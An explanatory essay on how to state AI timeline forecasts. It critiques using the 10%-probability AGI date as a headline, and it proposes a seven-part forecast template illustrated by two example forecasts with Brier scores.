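The forum post *AI Risk timelines* (2026) proposes leading with the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and treating it as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. Its author put that date in 2026, based on a collection of public forecasts. The author argues that AGI could lead to human extinction, so waiting until AGI is as likely as not to have arrived would be reckless. Adapting an analogy from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the post says that if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing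 this year, humanity would be doing far more to prepare than it is doing about AI.

The argument is sound as a rule for preparation. People insure against fires that are much less likely than 10%. If a safeguard takes four years to build and has to be ready before the risk reaches 10%, work must start at least four years before the 10% date, whatever the median date is.

Commenters objected to the evidence and the milestone. One of the forecasts behind the date counted a system as "weak AGI" if it could pass a type of Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn a video game. A commenter pointed out that none of these abilities makes a system dangerous. The author replied that a single system had to do all four, so it would be general enough to do much else. The commenter answered that a company could train one network on just those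 tasks. Others rejected the 10%, and one put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 far below 1 in 10,000.

Another problem with a 10% date is that greater uncertainty alone can make it earlier, so a forecaster who knows less can report a more alarming date. In the earlier example, widening the forecast moved the 10% date from one year away to six months away, while the median stayed at three years.

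The 10% date will also usually pass without AGI arriving. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the 10% date is always one year away. A forecaster who announced it every January would have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of seeing five dates in a row pass, even if every forecast was calibrated. Given the reaction to AI 2027, the public probably wouldn't take this well. The 10% date is useful to people who plan safeguards, but it should always appear with its probability and a later date, as in "10% by 2027 and 50% by 2030".

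### A template

A complete forecast has seven parts:

| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Milestone | The event, and who decides whether it has happened |
| Date | The last day on which it counts |
| Probability | A number, next to any word such as "likely" |
| Condition | The events that would void the forecast, in terms anyone can check |
| Chance that the condition holds | A number, with the overall probability that follows from it |
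| Date of the forecast | The day on which the forecaster held this view |
| What would count as a miss | The result that would count against the forecaster, and any earlier signs |

The milestone is the hardest part of a transformative AI forecast to define. A commenter criticised Ord's version, which included doubling the rate of technological progress, as too vague to check. Ord replied that precise substitutes can fail to capture what matters. For example, if the milestone is AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, the forecast depends on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, which hardly matters for planning. A named panel of judges is a reasonable compromise, because the judges can apply a meaningful but vague definition and still answer yes or no.

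A forecast needs to include the date it was made because views change quickly. In April 2026, a few months after Kokotajlo gave his distribution, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. By November, the group's forecast was earlier still. Quoting the early-2026 figures without their date misrepresents what Kokotajlo thinks now.

Forecasters also need to define what counts as a miss, because one failure can't refute an 85% forecast. They can name earlier signs that would change their minds. Lifland and Kokotajlo did something similar when they graded AI 2027 by its pace, which let them measure how far reality lagged the scenario before 2027 began.

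"Transformative AI is highly likely soon, barring collapse" can become two different forecasts. Their probabilities and thresholds are illustrative, and both assume that transformative AI wouldn't arrive by the deadline if a collapse came first.

A confident forecaster might write:

> As of 5 December 2026, transformative AI is highly likely (85%) to arrive by 31 December 2035, provided that world output doesn't first fall by a quarter or more within two years. There is a 97% chance that this condition holds, so the overall probability is 82%. These figures allow for a deliberate slowdown. In 2037, a named panel of economists will decide whether AI had at least doubled the rate of technological progress by the deadline. If the condition holds and the panel says no, this forecast will have missed. If no company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2029, I will lower the 85% to below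 60%.

A doubtful forecaster might write:

> As of 5 December 2026, transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 31 December 2035, with the same condition, panel and allowance for a slowdown. The condition has a 95% chance of holding, so the overall probability is 19%. Arrival does not become highly likely until about 2085. If the panel says yes, this forecast missed. If a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 and American productivity growth doubles within the next two years, I will raise the 20% to above 50%.

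Both forecasters could have agreed with the original sentence, one taking "soon" to mean nine years and the other nearly sixty. Their overall probabilities for the same event, 82% and 19%, now make the disagreement visible. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the confident forecaster would score 0.03 if transformative AI arrives by the deadline and 0.67 if it doesn't. The doubtful forecaster would score 0.66 if it arrives and 0.04 if it doesn't. Both would have a reason to revise their forecasts long before the panel votes, once they see whether a Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived by the end of the decade.
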